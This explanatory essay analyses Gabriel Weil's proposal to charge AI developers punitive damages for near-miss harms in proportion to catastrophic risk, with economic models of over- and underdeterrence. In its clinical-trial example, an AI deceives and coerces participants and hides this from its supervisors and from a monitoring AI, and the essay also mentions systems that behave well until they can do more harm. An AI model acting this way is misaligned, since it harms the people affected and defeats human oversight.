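# Punitive damages for AI catastrophe risk: the costs of setting them too high or too low

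## How punitive damages would put a price on AI catastrophe

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay beyond what compensates the victim. In January 2024 the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a new use for them in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024). When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, its developer would also pay for the catastrophe, in proportion to how likely it was. Weil starts from the view that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

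The size of such a payment depends on estimates of an event that has not happened, which could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Developers can risk other people's lives at little cost to themselves if the award is too low, but an award that is too high may stop useful AI or push its development into another country.

### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a car crash, a punch or a botched operation. The injured person sues, and the usual remedy is compensatory damages, a sum meant to restore the victim to their position before the injury. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish malicious, reckless or fraudulent conduct and deter others from it, according to *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The punitive multiplier is the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in a case.

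Whether a defendant has to pay depends on which of two rules applies. Under negligence, defendants pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay for the harm they caused, however careful they were. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil wants courts to put advanced AI in the same class, but they have not yet done so. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

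The choice of rule affects what a court examines. After a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow in AI cases. He thinks a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for releasing a system that nobody knows how to make safe. Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. A Pennsylvania court has said that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would forgive an AI developer for saying the danger was impossible to prevent. Weil would allow punitive damages under either rule, so his proposal does not depend on who is right.

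### Why ordinary damages stop working

Someone who expects to pay for the accidents they cause has a reason to avoid them. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, and liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. This works only if the defendant can pay and a court can collect.

A large AI disaster could make it impossible to collect damages. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a lesser catastrophe might still leave the courts unable to function. Even if the courts survived, a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the deaths. In episode 28 of the podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil puts the largest available liability policies at about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about a thousand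 deaths.

Once liability would bankrupt a company, additional harm costs it nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage and is more profitable. The second adds $40 billion to the expected harm, but under strict liability the developer loses everything it owns in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Ramakrishnan treats the example as a reason to prefer negligence, because a careful firm then has some chance of escaping liability and keeping its assets. Weil addresses the same problem by imposing punitive damages for an earlier, smaller accident that the firm can survive.

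He calls a risk uninsurable if no firm or insurer could pay for the harm and no court could enforce a judgment for it. The threshold at which harm becomes uninsurable is partly an empirical question. In the AXRP interview, he suggests setting it low at first and letting developers raise it by buying more insurance. If a developer can show that it has a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages would cover harm up to $100 billion, and punitive damages would be calculated only from the risk of harm above that amount.

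### Charging for the near-miss

A near-miss, in this scheme, is a harm small enough to compensate whose cause could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue.

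The system was misaligned, meaning that it pursued something its operators did not want, and this happened to come out in a single drug trial. Another misaligned system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. The people who deployed this one could not have been confident beforehand which kind they had, and Weil wants them to pay damages for taking that risk.

He supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Divided among the 100 plaintiffs, that adds $20 million in punitive damages to each one's $100,000, a punitive multiplier of 200.

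For cases in which the victims differ from one another, Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), gives a general formula:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for one plaintiff | $20 million |
| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct | $2 billion |
| CP | Compensatory damages for this plaintiff | $100,000 |
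| CT | Total expected compensable harm from the defendant's conduct | $10 million |
| EP | Elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury | Equal to EA |
| EA | Average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms | Equal to EP |

Elasticity measures how much the precautions against an injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. All the trial participants were harmed by the same deception, so the last fraction equals 1 and has no effect.

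To see how that fraction works, suppose the deception injured only 50 of the participants, and the other 50 fell ill because of a clerical dosing error that had no bearing on any catastrophe. The elasticities are then 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, with an average of 0.5. Each participant injured by the deception receives $2 billion × 0.01 × 2, or $40 million in punitive damages, and the others receive none. The total is still $2 billion, because N determines its size and the elasticities only determine how it is divided among the victims.

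A developer therefore cannot reduce its punitive bill by making the small accidents rarer or milder while the risk of catastrophe stays the same. But a developer that eliminates the small accidents altogether pays nothing, however large N is. In an online reply to a critic under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could reward companies for removing the warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger, so he wants the formula to put heavy weight on elasticity. That weighting helps direct the charge to the right accidents, but it has no effect on a company that has none.

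The scheme also depends on near-misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil reckons that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum if there are 1,000 near-misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that sum if there are ten. If the largest insurable sum is $10 billion, the limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion respectively.

Taxing risky AI systems would avoid waiting for accidents, but Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, explains in the AXRP interview why he does not propose it. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a government knows what to tax. Two AI systems of the same size may differ enormously in how dangerous they are, and nobody can yet measure that difference at release, though there is more evidence after a failure.

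### What happens when the numbers are wrong

Weil wants the damages developers expect to pay to be about equal to the harm they expect to cause. The calibration ratio, k, is the liability a developer expects to pay divided by the harm it expects to cause. A court has set damages correctly if k is 1, too high if k is above 1 and too low if k is below 1.

If the numbers in the clinical trial are true and the injuries were certain from the start, the developer expected to cause $2.01 billion of harm, and a court that awards that amount sets k at 1. If the jury puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% instead of 0.2%, the award rises to $20.01 billion and k to about 10. If the system was worth $5 billion, all of it to the developer, deploying it would have left society about $3 billion better off. But a developer that foresees the $20.01 billion award will not deploy it. Liability so heavy that it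 stops conduct whose benefits to society exceed its costs is called overdeterrence.

If the jury settles on 0.02%, the bill falls to $210 million and k to about 0.1. A system worth only $1 billion now looks like a good investment, although society loses about $1 billion by its deployment. This is underdeterrence: liability so light that firms take risks whose costs to society exceed their benefits. (Both sums become harder when some of the benefit goes to people other than the developer.)

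The size of the catastrophe is as uncertain as its probability. Weil also considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. This charge is 40 times larger than in the clinical trial, although the probability is 2,000 times smaller and no value is placed on future generations. Courts in injury cases tend to value a lost life less than regulators do, which would reduce the charge.

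A jury may also misjudge the link between the accident and the catastrophe. Deceiving trial volunteers might be an early sign that a system would one day escape human control, or it might be an isolated fault. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that courts will find many harms that reliably accompany uninsurable risk, and doubts that the resulting awards would make clear to developers what to fix. The formula offers little protection against this error because it compares each plaintiff's elasticity with the average, so a set of accidents that are all weakly linked to catastrophe produces the same total award as a set that are all strongly linked.

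CT is another weak point. The formula defines it as the compensable harm the developer should have expected, but Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system did before its withdrawal from the market. The two figures agree only if the accident was certain to happen. Suppose the clinical trial had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong. The developer then faces a 10% chance of paying $2.01 billion, or an expected payment of $201 million, against about $2 billion of expected harm. The ratio k is about 0.1 even though the jury got every other number right. If CT is instead set to the expected harm, as the definition requires, it is $1 million and the punitive total comes to $20 billion. That restores k to 1, but $20 billion is twice what the largest insurance policies cover.

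Estimating N is the hardest task, and Weil hopes that safety researchers will help. Evaluators would list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and, for each one, multiply the chance that the system is capable of it, the chance that a capable system would do it, and the harm. The sum is a lower bound, because the list will omit scenarios nobody thought of. The relevant risk is what a reasonable person would have foreseen at deployment, so the accident may suggest which scenarios to examine but should not raise their probabilities. Weil gives the accident a larger role in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, saying that the way a system fails provides new information about how risky its deployment was. The two positions are compatible if the accident shows what the developer should have known, though a jury may find it hard to separate that from what only the accident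 revealed.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a formula meant to leave judges and juries less discretion. It would raise punitive damages for each item that an incident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. In the AXRP interview, Weil calls the formula fairly arbitrary and says he prefers a rough estimate of the right quantity to a precise measure of something else. He is not very worried about erratic juries, because developers respond to the average award they expect, and only a systematic bias would mislead them. But if juries err by the same factor in both directions, the average award is still too high. If half of all juries set the probability ten times too high and half set it ten times too low, the average award is about five times the correct one.

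### Where the proposal stands

No known court decision has adopted Weil's scheme. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and Weil accepts that plaintiffs could seldom prove either in a case of AI harm. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages under the existing standard, which includes "reckless indifference to the rights of others," if it released a dangerous model and then pleaded that it had no way to reduce the danger. But judges and juries adjust such awards to how badly the defendant behaved, so an award under current law might be nowhere near N.

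The multiplier is the other obstacle. Judges read the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution as limiting the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and a ratio of 200 might exceed that limit, although Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* calls using punitive damages this way unprecedented and possibly unconstitutional. It favors a government scheme that would insure developers against catastrophe and charge them according to their risk. It predicts that this would lead to less litigation and give developers clearer signals about what to fix. The scheme would require an estimate of the same risk before any accident had happened.

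Weil believes that state courts already have the power to drop the malice requirement, but he would prefer legislation, because developers need to expect the liability when they decide what to release, and a rule that emerges from years of lawsuits may come too late. He also wants the law to require developers to carry insurance in proportion to the harm their systems could do, so that a company that dismisses the danger still has to persuade a more cautious insurer. He presented a framework consisting of the insurance requirement, strict liability and punitive damages at Harvard in February 2026, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The article is due in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027 under a new title, "Closing the AI Accountability Gap".

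## Theory: what a wrong award does to a developer's choices

Weil's proposal extends an older economic theory, in which punitive damages make up for the times an injurer escapes liability. A company with a one-in-four chance of having to pay for $1 million of harm expects to pay only $250,000. If courts award four times the harm whenever they hold the company liable, it expects to pay $1 million and has the right incentive to be careful. The award should therefore equal the harm divided by the probability of having to pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) conclude in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

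On this view, how outrageous the conduct was has no bearing on deterrence. If an angry jury adds to the award, the expected payment exceeds the expected harm. Companies then take precautions that cost more than they save, or give up products worth having. Calandrillo (2012) argues that defendants who have escaped liability before should pay punitive damages even if they did nothing egregious, but that enormous awards for morally offensive conduct can overdeter and raise prices. Polinsky and Shavell allow punitive damages for a second purpose, to take away the illicit gains that individuals get from malicious acts. They add that an award against a corporation often punishes its shareholders and customers rather than the employees who were to blame.

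The chance that a developer pays after an AI catastrophe could be zero, and an award can't be calculated by dividing by zero. Weil would instead award damages for near-misses, so the relevant probability is the chance that a near-miss happens and leads to a judgment. That chance may also be well below one, and the award would then still need a multiplier.

### Alternatives to the multiplier

In *Deterrence and Damages*, the legal scholar Craswell (1999) accepts that the multiplier works but shows that it is seldom necessary. In one example, a factory runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of harm. A precaution that reduces the harm to $5 million would save society $10,000 on average, so the factory should take it if it costs less than that. If the factory pays for only one leak in four, the precaution saves it just $2,500. Quadrupling the damages raises that saving back to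 $10,000.

This assumes that the factory's chance of paying stays at 25% whatever it does. In practice, prosecutors concentrate on the worst offenders, victims with small injuries are less likely to sue, and juries give well-behaved defendants the benefit of the doubt. If the precaution also reduces the chance of liability from 25% to 10%, the factory's expected bill falls from $15,000 to $5,000, a saving of $10,000 without any multiplier. A fixed multiplier of four would save the factory $40,000 for a precaution worth $10,000.

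The factory in this example takes the right precautions even though it pays only $5,000 for $50,000 of expected harm, a calibration ratio of 0.1, because its care level depends on how quickly its payment falls as it becomes safer. A low award can still lead to too much activity, since activity depends on the size of the payment, and a company that pays for only a tenth of the harm it causes will operate too many factories.

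Craswell describes several ways to set penalties when better behavior lowers the chance of having to pay. If a factory's precaution reduces that chance only from 25% to 20%, a fixed multiplier of two or a flat fine of $20 million gives the factory the right incentive. The standard rule would set the multiplier at four or five. If the precaution instead reduces the chance from 25% to 5%, the best fixed multiplier is 0.8, and even ordinary compensation is slightly too high. Legislators could also tighten or relax the legal standard, or cap the largest awards.

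These alternatives usually need smaller awards, which helps when defendants have limited assets, but they are harder to calculate. The standard rule requires an estimate of the harm and of the chance that the defendant will have to pay for it. A fixed multiplier also requires an estimate of how both would change if the defendant behaved slightly better or worse. A legislature could commission statistics and adjust the multiplier over time, but nobody has a record of AI near-misses to start from.

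The advantage of the standard multiplier is clearest when liability is strict and the activity is one that society might want less of. Weil's proposal fits those conditions fairly well, because he wants strict liability for AI and wants developers to reconsider whether to release dangerous systems. The size of the awards is still a reason to consider the alternatives.

Litigation costs complicate the rule further. Hylton and Miceli (2005) point out in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* that larger awards bring in more plaintiffs. If only one victim in ten sues, the standard rule sets the multiplier at ten. But if the larger award leads every victim to sue, the injurer pays ten times the harm.

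Lawsuits also use up money that society could spend on something else. Hylton and Miceli imagine an accident that costs the victim $100. It has a 75% chance of happening if the injurer is careless and a 25% chance if the injurer spends $20 on care, and a lawsuit costs each side $61. If victims never sue, the injurer spends nothing on care and the average loss to society is $75. If they do sue, the injurer takes care, but society pays $20 for the care and has a 25% chance of losing $222 in harm and legal costs, for an average total of $75.50. Making the injurer bear the full cost requires a multiplier of 1.38. Society is slightly better off with a multiplier below 0.61, because then suing wouldn't be worthwhile for any victim. Hylton and Miceli use RAND Corporation data on American lawsuits to estimate that the multiplier that best deters is about 2 for torts in general and 1.5 for car accidents.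 They find no case on these grounds for multiplying medical malpractice damages.

Courts may need to lower the multiplier even if every victim already sues, because the parties spend more on lawyers when more is at stake. *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that the best award can then lie anywhere from zero to the harm plus the victim's legal costs. In the paper's main example, each side spends $2,500 plus 30% of the damages, and the best award for an accident that does $10,000 of harm is $5,459. If each side instead spends $2,500 plus 10% of the damages, the best award rises to $8,590.

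Another reason to limit awards applies when the victims are the company's own customers. Larger awards raise the product's price, so customers pay more in advance for a small chance of a large payment later, which makes those who dislike risk worse off. Simulations in *Damage Multipliers in Market Relationships* (Craswell 1996) suggest reducing the multiplier by 4% to 40% for this reason. The adjustment matters less for an AI catastrophe, because most of the people at risk would not be the developer's customers.

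### A model of safety spending

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of any real system. A developer is about to release an AI system that carries $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm, the same figure as in Weil's clinical trial example. The developer can reduce this harm by spending more on safety, with diminishing returns:

Remaining harm = $2 billion × e^(−x/c)

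Here x is safety spending and c is $100 million, which means that every $69 million spent on safety halves the harm that remains. The developer expects to pay k times the remaining harm in damages. It chooses x to minimize its own total cost:

x + k × $2 billion × e^(−x/c)

The developer keeps spending on safety as long as another dollar removes more than a dollar of expected liability. It stops after spending x = c × ln(20k), when the remaining harm has fallen to c/k. The 20 is the initial harm of $2 billion divided by c. If k is below 0.05, the developer spends nothing.

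| k | Safety spending | Remaining expected harm | Total cost to society | Extra cost compared with k = 1 | Developer's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $69 million | $1,000 million | $1,070 million | $670 million | $170 million |
| 0.5 | $230 million | $200 million | $430 million | $31 million | $330 million |
| 1 | $300 million | $100 million | $400 million | None | $400 million |
| 2 | $370 million | $50 million | $420 million | $19 million | $470 million |
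| 10 | $530 million | $10 million | $540 million | $140 million | $630 million |

Setting the award ten times too low costs society almost five times as much as setting it ten times too high. When the award is too high, the developer spends an extra $230 million on safety and reduces expected harm by another $90 million, for a net loss of $140 million. When the award is too low, the developer saves $230 million but leaves an extra $900 million of expected harm in place, for a net loss of $670 million.

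The costs of small errors are much closer to symmetrical. Doubling the correct award costs society $19 million and halving it costs $31 million, both small compared with the $2 billion at stake. As the error grows, the cost of an excessive award rises slowly, with the logarithm of the error, because each further increase in k adds only a little more safety spending. The cost of an inadequate award rises almost in proportion to the error.

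The corrections for litigation costs are small on this scale. If each side spends 30% of the damages on lawyers, the best k in this model falls from 1 to about 0.77. That is a smaller reduction than in Polinsky and Shavell's example, partly because the model has no fixed legal costs and lets the developer reduce the risk as far as it likes. Getting this adjustment right helps little if the court cannot tell a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 2% chance.

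Developers also face pressure from outside the courts. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that liability may add little to the safety of many products, because companies lose sales if their products hurt customers and often have to meet safety regulations. Suppose lost sales and regulation together affect the developer as much as damages equal to 20% of the remaining harm. If court awards alone would set k at 0.1, the combined pressure equals a k of 0.3, and the cost of the low award falls from $670 million to about $113 million. If the award was already correct, the extra pressure costs society less than $2 million. This is a good argument for tolerating low awards where customers can see the danger and would themselves be the victims. It is weaker for a catastrophe that would mostly harm strangers, because a developer might then lose few sales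 by taking the risk.

### The decision to release

The developer's own cost, in the last column of the table, determines whether it releases the system at all. Suppose the system would earn a profit of $500 million before safety spending and liability. It would also provide $5 billion of external benefit, meaning gains to people other than the developer. If k is 1, the developer's costs are $400 million, so it releases the system and keeps $100 million. Society gains $5.5 billion at a cost of $400 million, a net benefit of $5.1 billion.

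If k is 10, the developer's costs are $630 million and it drops the project. Society then loses $5.1 billion, assuming no competitor provides the same benefit. That is about 36 times the loss from excessive care under the same tenfold error. The developer drops the project at any k above about 2.7.

External benefits can also make a correct award harmful. If the profit were $350 million instead of $500 million, the developer would drop the project at a k of 1, because it would pay for all the harm it expects to cause but receive only a small part of the benefit. Society would have gained almost $5 billion from the project.

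The losses can be much larger when liability is too low. Take a more dangerous system that would earn a profit of $1 billion but has a 20% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $200 billion of expected harm. If k is 1, the developer spends $760 million on safety, which reduces the expected harm to $100 million, and it still makes money. Without any liability, it spends nothing on safety and the expected harm stays at $200 billion, which leaves society about $199 billion worse off than when k is 1.

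Even a badly miscalculated award would prevent most of that loss. If k is 0.1, so that the award is a tenth of the correct amount, the developer of this system spends $530 million on safety and leaves $1 billion of expected harm. Society loses $670 million compared with the correct award, the same as with the less dangerous system. In this model, the first few cents of liability per dollar of harm prevent most of the loss that would occur with no liability. This conclusion assumes that about half a billion dollars of safety spending can reduce the risk two hundredfold, which may be far too optimistic for advanced AI.

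Which error is worse depends partly on how the external benefit compares with the harm that safety spending would prevent. The $199 billion loss is larger than the $5.1 billion loss because the second system is much more dangerous. Underdeterrence is not always worse. If the first system offered $500 billion of external benefit, dropping it would be the greater loss. The project's profitability also matters. If a project barely covers its costs, an excessive award may lead the developer to drop it. A highly profitable project would go ahead with more safety spending than it needs, which is a much smaller loss.

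If safety spending is ineffective, an award that is too high can cost society more than one that is too low. Suppose nothing the developer does can reduce the original $2 billion of expected harm, and the developer receives all the system's benefits. It should release the system only if those benefits exceed $2 billion. If k is 10, it faces a charge of $20 billion and drops any system worth less than that, which can cost society up to $18 billion. If k is 0.1, it faces a charge of $200 million and releases any system worth more than that, which can cost society up to $1.8 billion. If the values of possible systems are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that as many are worth between $200 million and $2 billion as between $2 billion and $20 billion, the high award costs almost five times as much on average as the low one, the exact reverse of the ratio for safety spending.

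Most real systems probably lie between these extremes, with some risk that money can remove and some that it cannot. In the accident example in Polinsky and Shavell's work on litigation costs, a tenth of the original risk remains however much the injurer spends. If $200 million of the $2 billion in the AI model also cannot be removed, the developer's own cost at a k of 10 rises from $630 million to about $2.6 billion, because it pays ten times over for harm it cannot prevent. At a k of 1, it rises only from $400 million to $590 million. Unavoidable risk therefore makes an excessive award much more likely to stop a project.

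### Random errors

Courts may set awards too high or too low on average, or they may be right on average but erratic from case to case. A risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average outcome, treats an equal chance of a $1 billion or a $3 billion award the same as a certain award of $2 billion. Under strict liability, it spends the same amount on safety in both cases. Craswell therefore suggests that jury errors may not matter if they have no systematic bias.

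Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, argues that punitive damages do substantial economic harm by imposing penalties at random. Viscusi compared American states that allow punitive damages with states that do not and found no significant deterrent effect on accident rates, chemical spills or medical malpractice injuries. If companies do not respond to the threat of punitive damages, erratic awards have no safety benefit to offset the harm they do.

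Jury errors are unbiased only if they average out in dollars. If juries award ten times the correct amount as often as they award a tenth of it, the average award is about five times too high (k is about 5). A developer in the model would then spend about $460 million on safety, and the total cost to society would be $82 million higher than with correct awards. The developer's own cost would be about $560 million, so it would also abandon the project that offers $500 million of profit and $5 billion of external benefit.

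#### Negligence

Suppose a court sets the negligence standard at the correct level of $300 million in safety spending and applies it without error. A developer that meets the standard pays no damages, so it has no reason to spend more even if k is 10 or 100. A developer that falls short of the standard pays k times the harm that remains. In the model, meeting the standard is cheaper whenever k is above about 0.37, so the developer meets it even when awards are moderately low or excessive by any amount. At a k of 0.1, however, the developer spends only $69 million and risks the lawsuits.

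Real courts make mistakes. As Craswell explains, drawing on earlier work with the economist John Calfee, a careful company may still lose a case, but its chance of losing usually shrinks as it takes more care. The company therefore has a reason to exceed the standard, and how far it goes depends on the size of the award. Suppose courts wrongly find against one in five developers that spend between $300 million and $450 million on safety, but never against one that spends more. If k is 1, a developer that meets the standard expects to pay $20 million because of these mistakes, so it would not spend another $150 million to avoid them. If k is 10, it expects to pay $200 million, so it spends the extra $150 million. Society loses about $73 million from this defensive spending.

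Legislators could avoid the problem by reserving very large awards for conduct so bad that no careful company would be mistaken for having done it. Craswell's examples of such a threshold are gross negligence and reckless disregard for safety. Awards above the multiplier rule would then do no harm, because a company could always avoid them by behaving well. This is an economic argument for the malice or recklessness requirement that Weil wants to drop. That requirement protects careful companies from overdeterrence, but it does not make them pay for the risk that remains after they have taken care, which is $100 million in the model. A developer that only has to meet the negligence standard will release a system worth $350 million to it, even though the system costs society $400 million in safety spending and expected harm.

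#### Risk aversion and limited assets

Companies that dislike risk respond to the spread of possible awards as well as to the average. Craswell points out that for such a company, a 25% chance of paying $20 million is more than four times as bad as a 25% chance of paying $5 million. So erratic awards deter too much even if their average is correct. Insurance removes much of this effect, and shareholders in a large public company can protect themselves by holding many different stocks. Neither protection is complete for AI developers. The awards may be larger than any available policy would cover, and diversification does not help shareholders if a change in the law raises the liability of all companies at once.

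Limited assets have the opposite effect. Suppose a developer has $2 billion and faces an award of either $1 billion or $3 billion with equal probability. The average award is the correct $2 billion, but the developer can pay only $2 billion of the larger one. It therefore expects to pay $1.5 billion, which lowers k to 0.75.

The same limit can turn a large upward bias into a downward one. If the correct award is $2 billion, but half of all juries award $20 billion and the other half award $200 million, a developer with unlimited money expects to pay $10.1 billion, so k is about 5. A developer with only $2 billion expects to pay $1.1 billion, so k is 0.55. The same juries would therefore overcharge the richest companies and undercharge a start-up.

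### When near-misses are rare

If only one in ten releases of a dangerous system leads to a near-miss, an award of $2 billion leaves k at 0.1, and the developer in the model spends $69 million on safety instead of the $300 million it should spend. Under the multiplier rule, the award would be $20 billion, though an observer who looked only at the trial might well think $2 billion excessive.

Weil's formula divides by CT, the compensable harm. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* defines CT as expected harm, and the formula makes this correction only under that definition. Weil's claim that a developer gains nothing in punitive damages by lowering CT alone is also true only under that definition. If courts estimated CT from the harm a system actually did, the formula would no longer make the correction.

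Craswell warns of a more general form of the same error. The multiplier has to reflect the chance of liability that the defendant faced when it chose its level of care. If a court considers only defendants who happened to leave enough evidence for a victim to win, the chance of liability is one, and the court applies no multiplier. A court makes this mistake when it treats the near-miss in front of it as though it had been certain. To avoid it, the court has to estimate how often similar releases end without an accident, but those releases do not lead to court cases.

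In the factory example, no multiplier was needed because better behavior reduced the chance of paying. Here, that effect isn't enough to fix the uncorrected award. Suppose the chance of a near-miss starts at one in ten, and safety spending reduces it in the same proportion as the risk of catastrophe. Each dollar of safety spending then reduces both the size of the award and the chance of paying it, which strengthens the incentive to spend. But the chance of paying keeps falling as the developer spends, and the developer still stops at $69 million, when the chance of a near-miss is one in twenty.

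The corrected award can look unjust. If a developer halves the frequency of near-misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe, the award after each near-miss rises from $20 billion to $40 billion. Craswell compares this effect of the multiplier to a tax on improvement. In the factory example with a 10% chance of liability, the standard rule would make the careful factory pay $50 million for a leak and the careless one only $24 million. These amounts are correct because the careful factory pays less often, but Craswell recognizes that they might offend people's sense of justice. A jury would have to accept that an accident deserves a larger penalty because it was unlikely.

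A correction of this size may also make a developer less careful if it cannot pay the award. Suppose a developer has $2 billion and faces a one-in-ten chance of a near-miss, regardless of its safety spending. Under the uncorrected formula, the award shrinks as the system becomes safer, so the developer spends $69 million on safety. Under the corrected formula, the award starts at $20 billion. The developer would have to spend $230 million on safety before the award fell to an amount it could pay in full, and until then its expected payment remains $200 million. Its cheapest choice is therefore to spend nothing on safety and accept a one-in-ten chance of bankruptcy.

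Craswell adds that larger penalties can encourage owners to keep less money in a company, leaving it even less able to pay. The usual alternative is to catch more offenders. If some near-misses go unnoticed or never reach court, better monitoring and incident reporting would raise the chance of a judgment and allow a smaller award. In the model, once that chance exceeds about one in five, spending the full $300 million on safety is cheaper for the same $2 billion developer than risking the loss of everything. Reporting cannot help if a system shows no warning signs before a catastrophe.

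## Theory: where to aim when the right award is unknown

A court that awards punitive damages for a near-miss has to name a single sum, even if it can't tell from the evidence whether the right one is $100 million or $50 billion. Its best choice depends on how likely it thinks each sum is to be right and on how much harm it would do by setting the award too high or too low.

A newsagent faces the same kind of problem when ordering tomorrow's papers. The newsagent loses money on every unsold copy, but also misses sales if the papers run out. If a missed sale costs more than an unsold copy, the newsagent should order enough for a busier day than average and accept that some papers will usually go unsold.

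### The quantile rule

Let T be the correct award, which nobody knows, and let A be the award the court makes. Suppose that every dollar by which A falls short of T costs society u, and every dollar by which A exceeds T costs society o. The court considers adding one more dollar to A. If A is still below T, that dollar saves u. If A has already reached T, it costs o. The extra dollar is worth adding as long as

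u × P(T > A) > o × P(T ≤ A)

where P is the probability that the court assigns to each case. The court should stop when the two sides are equal. If F(A) is the probability that the correct award is A or less, the stopping point is

F(A) = u / (u + o)

The best award is the u/(u + o) quantile of the court's beliefs about the right award, where u is the harm from each dollar too little and o is the harm from each dollar too much. If the two errors are equally harmful, that is the median. If a dollar too little does three times as much harm as a dollar too much, the fraction is 3/4, and the court should pick the sum that it thinks has a 75% chance of being high enough.

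Suppose the court's median estimate of the right award, T, is $2 billion, the figure from Weil's clinical trial, and its beliefs are lognormal, so the natural logarithm of T follows a bell curve. The right award is then as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the court is 90% sure that the right award is between $75 million and $54 billion.

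| Cost of a dollar too little, compared with a dollar too much | Quantile | Best award |
|---|---|---|
| One-third as much | 25% | $0.52 billion |
| The same | 50% | $2 billion |
| Three times as much | 75% | $7.7 billion |
| Ten times as much | 91% | $29 billion |

Moving from the first row to the third raises the award 15-fold. Whether to err high or low matters this much because the court is so uncertain about the right award. If the log standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 2, the same move would only double the award.

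### Two kinds of unbiased award

Weil accepts erratic juries as long as they have no systematic bias. When beliefs about the right award have a long upper tail, "no bias" could mean aiming for the median, the mean or something else. The median is the best award if each dollar of error does the same harm in either direction. If the harm instead grows with the square of the error, so that missing by $10 billion is a hundred times as bad as missing by $1 billion, the mean is best. For a lognormal belief, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the log standard deviation. In the example, the mean is $2 billion × e², or $14.8 billion.

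Both rules treat high and low errors alike, yet one award is more than seven times the other. An award of $2 billion will be too high as often as it is too low, but developers will pay far less on average than the harm they risk. If courts award $14.8 billion instead, they will charge the right amount on average but too much 84% of the time, and anyone who could check the true figures afterwards might well conclude that juries were biased.

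The mean is the better target, because an award works as a price. If systems are equally dangerous but differ in value to their developers, an award of A stops every system worth less than A. Raising the award slightly also stops systems worth about A, and for each of these society gives up A and avoids an expected harm of T. The court does not know T, so it should raise the award until A equals its mean estimate of T. The mean also minimizes society's expected cost in the earlier model of safety spending, even though setting the award ten times too low costs more in that model than setting it ten times too high.

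This result holds only if developers can pay the award, keep all the benefits of their systems and face a charge that covers every kind of harm. The quantile rule is more flexible because u and o can reflect any reason that one error is worse than the other. A court that aims at the mean acts as if setting the award a dollar too low were 5.3 times as bad as setting it a dollar too high.

The mean is hard to rely on because it depends heavily on the scenarios the court knows least about. Nearly two-thirds of the $14.8 billion comes from values above $54 billion, to which the court assigns a 5% probability. If a judge excluded those values as too speculative, the mean would fall to about $5.6 billion. If the log standard deviation were 2.5 instead of 2, the mean would rise to about $46 billion. The median would barely change in the first case and would stay at $2 billion in the second.

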